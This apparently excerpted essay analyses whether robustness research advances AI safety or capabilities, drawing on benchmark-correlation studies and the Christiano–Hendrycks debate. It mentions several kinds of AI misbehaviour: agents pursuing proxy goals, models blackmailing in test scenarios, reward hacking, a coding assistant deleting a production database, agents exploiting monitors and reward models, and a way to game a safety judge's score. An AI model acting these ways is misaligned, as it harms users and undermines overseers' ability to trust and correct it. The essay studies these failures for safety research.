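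Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means flagging unfamiliar inputs. They found that image classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at it, so a team could report progress in safety after just training a better classifier. But some methods improved detection without substantially raising accuracy, so they pass the test.

They treat truthfulness similarly, dividing it into accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its success) and honesty. Improving accuracy clearly advances general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

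### How a method can pass while the goal stays wrong

The test measures capability on typical tasks, so a method can make skills much more robust on untypical ones without counting as a capabilities externality. Suppose researchers train a CoinRun agent to handle changes of contrast. It now survives 90% of strangely coloured levels instead of 50%, and its score on ordinary levels stays the same. The safety metric has risen and general capability has not, so the method passes the test. But if the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level, it will now run past a displaced coin in 90% of those strangely coloured levels instead of 50%.

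In terms of the earlier illustration, the method has raised r (the chance that the system stays competent) but has not changed q (the chance that a competent system's goal is wrong). To detect this, researchers would need to take a third measurement, of how often the system competently does the wrong thing when a likely proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. In CoinRun, they would have to move the coin as well as change the contrast.

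The stricter version of the test can also reject work that would improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a better model of the world makes an agent more capable but may also make it less likely to cause unforeseen harm. The same improvement made it easier for the planner with a faulty reward model to reach the wrong goal. Whether the capabilities externality is desirable depends on the agent's goal, which neither measurement covers.

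### How closely safety scores follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study to measure how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

They collected scores for 27 base language models and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the scores into a single capability score, the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each of more than 20 safety measures, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order and 0% no relation. For image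 classifiers, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy and tested 63 models trained to resist attacks and 44 standard ones.

Their results for robustness and calibration varied widely:

| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos and altered wording | 65.5% |
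| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that a program optimizes piece by piece | −28.4% |
| PGD | Tiny changes to an image, computed to mislead the classifier | −41.8% |
| Brier score | Calibration and accuracy together | 95.5% (language), 98.5% (images) |
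| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% (language), 15.2% (images) |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so scores on ANLI and ImageNet-A track general ability at least as closely as scores on a typical capability benchmark do. They call such fixed tests static and contrast them with dynamic attacks, such as GCG and PGD, which search for a weakness. More capable chat models were, if anything, slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks, so scale alone was not fixing this vulnerability.

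The two calibration measures show how a metric can mix safety with capability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turns out to be true. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement,

where the refinement part shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Take a model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is only 0.0475. A comparison of Brier scores would make the second model look much better calibrated, although it is only more accurate.

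About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These correlations are across different models, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's test concerns a method's effect on one model. A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful if researchers hold the model fixed, but Ren and colleagues report that conventions for doing this have been weak.

Ren and colleagues also list the argument that robust alignment is distinct from robust capabilities among "dubious intuitive arguments". In response, they report that two popular tests of how well models satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with capability at 78.7% and 62.1%. These correlations are good evidence that researchers should not use those scores to claim progress on alignment, but they do little to show that goals improve with skills, because the tests were not built to distinguish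 a proxy from the intended goal. Ren and colleagues partly concede this, writing that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them.

### Measurements from 2026

Two later studies suggest that the safety half of the test is less trustworthy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, so whether a method appears to improve safety may depend on which benchmark its developers choose. BBQ-accuracy, a bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

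Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how many of its alarms are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

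F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

With π at 0.527, the result is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. A method that pushed one of those five towards calling everything unsafe could raise that model's score with no gain in capability. The method would then pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, even though the model would be no better at telling danger from safety.

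Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge tended to do better on customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). That fits the warning about capability robustness, although correlations from so few models can change greatly when more are added. Two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. Developers can also change the pattern, as Anthropic did when it trained later Claude models to stop blackmailing people in a similar test.

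### Whether safety work may make products more valuable

In January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea that capability research is bad and alignment research good. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he called the two "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each had helped the other. In the comments on the transcript, Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks disagreed about what this implies for safety researchers.

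Christiano did not accept that making AI more capable makes it safer, but he agreed with Altman that much safety work also makes AI more useful. His main examples were robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He thought avoiding such work would be a mistake, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety only to delay AI adoption slightly.

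Hendrycks replied that they need not make this sacrifice. He said that most research on adversarial robustness, along with anomaly detection and work on reading a model's internals, improves safety without improving general capabilities. He also wanted a strict rule that researchers aim for minimal externalities, rather than weigh benefits against harms each time. He thought this would lead to better decisions because researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work and have incentives to see it favourably.

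Christiano countered that unreliability keeps businesses from using AI for many purposes, so any research that made practical systems more robust would make products more valuable. Hendrycks accepted this but distinguished value to customers from general capability, by which he meant broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. He pointed out that adversarial robustness usually lowers ImageNet accuracy. He added that if it ever became the best way to raise accuracy, capability researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else.

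Much of the disagreement comes from these two definitions. Robustness research can be free of externalities under Hendrycks's definition, but successful robustness research rarely can be under Christiano's. Christiano's is closer to what the warning requires, because a system's ability to pursue a goal in the real world depends on how often its skills work there. But Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, that researchers should accept the externality.

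Christiano suggested scoring research as its safety progress minus X times the speed-up it causes in AI development. He preferred 10 units of safety with one of capability to one unit of safety with none. By his formula, the research with no capability gain scores higher only if X exceeds 9. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Hendrycks thought the effect could be much larger. He argued that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, had made ChatGPT arrive sooner and drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed the publicity around ChatGPT's release more than the research behind it.

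Neither side had data that could settle the size of the speed-up. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that human feedback was not very important to companies' profits because simpler methods worked nearly as well. It adds that if alignment researchers avoided every useful problem, they would lack the engineering experience to implement later safety proposals. But a comment on *A note about differential technological development* warns that the benefits to alignment mostly lie in the future, so researchers can use them to justify whatever they already do. Hendrycks, commenting elsewhere as dan h, therefore asks for experimental evidence and calls common sense an unreliable guide to deep learning.

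Some researchers would go further than Christiano and advance certain capabilities on purpose. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes improving how language models reason about questions whose answers can't be checked, such as philosophical ones, because safety research needs this more than other work does. Such a project would fail Hendrycks's rule, but it might still pass the original balance test if a safety metric could be found for it.

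### Unreliability as a brake on deployment

Another objection is that robustness research can help bring systems with wrong goals to market. Nobody can sell a household robot that cleans well but occasionally kills a child. Such obvious breakdowns keep a system off the market, along with any wrong goals it may have. Once researchers fix the breakdowns, people will buy the system and give it more to do, and a goal failure that testing missed will have far more opportunities to cause harm.

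In the earlier illustration, better skills raised the chance of misdirection in each new situation from 2.5% to 4.5%. If the more reliable system were also used ten times as much, there would be 18 times as many misdirected actions. If the researchers also halved q, there would still be nine times as many.

As that last figure suggests, the objection in its general form counts against correcting goals as well as making skills robust, since either can persuade people to use a system more. Hendrycks replied to Christiano that people are more likely to deploy any system they consider safe, and that this reasoning "proves too much". It would count even against discussing AI risk in public, because discussion attracts investment. Safety engineers in other industries know that protection can create a false sense of security, but they still try to make things safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend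 watching for this, and Hendrycks considers the effect on deployment very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities.

The reply is a good argument against a general ban on safety research, but a weaker defence of methods that remove only breakdowns. Better brakes may encourage people to drive more, but they also reduce the risk of crashing. Training a robot not to drop things doesn't reduce the risk that it will follow the wrong goal.

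Unreliability's value as a brake also depends on whether it deters organizations from deploying a system. It did not stop Michigan from using a faulty fraud program on thousands of people, and a coding assistant was already on sale when it deleted a production database. Deterrence matters most if wrong goals do little harm in weak systems and suddenly do great harm in strong ones. If the harm grows gradually, wide use of imperfect systems will reveal some of it while people can still correct it.

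### Failures that companies will fix anyway

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to choose problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Capability failures are seldom neglected, because a company whose product breaks down loses customers. Many also fade as models grow. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a safety property correlates closely with capability, researchers may do more good by working on problems that will persist in larger models.

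This argument is about whether robustness research makes any difference, rather than whether it does harm. If a company would have fixed a breakdown within a year anyway, a safety team that fixes it now gains a year of fewer accidents, and may also bring forward by a year any goal failures that the breakdown had concealed. The team could instead have spent that time on a wrong goal that nobody else was looking for.

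But Rabanser and colleagues found that some failures in AI agents do not go away quickly. Hendrycks gives the example of Tesla, which had collected enormous amounts of driving data without solving its cars' robustness problems. Those problems were difficult but hardly neglected, so the example is stronger evidence that accuracy does not bring robustness than that robustness needs more safety researchers.

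Safety researchers have more reason to work on deliberate attacks than on ordinary capability failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow field, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, are highly vulnerable to such attacks. It suggests that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance, and the low correlations for jailbreaks and PGD fit this view. So the neglectedness argument applies mainly to the ordinary failures that users notice and complain about.

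### Ngo's definition of alignment research

Richard Ngo, whose work with Chan and Mindermann supplied the planner example, doubts that anyone can sort individual projects by their effects on alignment and capabilities. Important discoveries tend to have uses that nobody foresaw, and researchers disagree about which effects are good because they expect different dangers. He thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than research. Much AI research is neither, because it improves performance only in a narrow field.

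He proposes judging research instead by how much it focuses on a system's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and by how much it seeks to understand the processes inside a system rather than just make the system work. He would reserve the term "alignment research" for work that is strong on both, such as research on the foundations of agency, and "capabilities research" for work that is weak on both, such as building larger models. He places adversarial robustness in between, because it concerns the worst case but relies mostly on practical fixes without much theory.

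These features are easier to recognise in advance than a project's eventual effects, and the emphasis on worst cases suits goal failures that are rare but very harmful. However, research with these features still needs to test the agent's goal. In CoinRun, researchers could search for the worst possible contrast and understand exactly how the agent's vision fails there without ever moving the coin to check whether the agent is pursuing it.

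### Five lines of research

The most useful questions about a robustness method are which failures it removes, how it affects the goal, and where in a larger system people will use it. Where it is used can change whether it improves safety. A capable agent can exploit weaknesses in a reward model or a monitor, whereas weaknesses in the agent itself may help people stop it, although criminals could exploit them too.

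Robust reward models have a better claim to be safety work than most robustness research. Developers could instead have people correct each exploit as the agent finds it, but people will not keep up unless the reward model generalizes from a few corrections. A robust reward model can still do harm if it reliably favours the wrong thing.

Domain randomization, which varies training situations at random, has a weaker claim to being safety work. Companies already have strong reasons to use it, and it corrects a goal only if it happens to vary the right feature. The most worrying evidence is against consistency training, which increased reward hacking in the largest models in one small study. The table gives the conditions under which each method would help or harm.

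| Line of research | A net gain if | A net loss if |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | The variation separates likely proxies from the intended goal, as moving the coin does. | It varies only what the skills depend on, such as contrast, and a wrong goal is both likely and much more harmful than a breakdown. |
| Adversarially robust classifiers | The classifier monitors another AI, or its own mistakes are the main danger, as when a car fails to see a pedestrian. | The classifier guides an agent with a harmful goal, and its errors were what kept the agent from succeeding or made it easy to stop. |
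| Robust reward models | The model scores what people really want, and an agent would otherwise learn to exploit its errors. | The model consistently rewards a substitute, such as reports that only look complete, so training teaches that goal more thoroughly. |
| Asking for help when unsure | The agent asks before it does anything irreversible, and the helper can see that it is heading for the wrong outcome. | The agent asks only about obstacles and stays confident about a wrong goal, while its caution persuades people to trust it with more. |
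| Consistency training | The model's usual behaviour is right and its errors are scattered. | The model's usual behaviour is a fault such as cheating, which the training makes more regular and harder to remove. |
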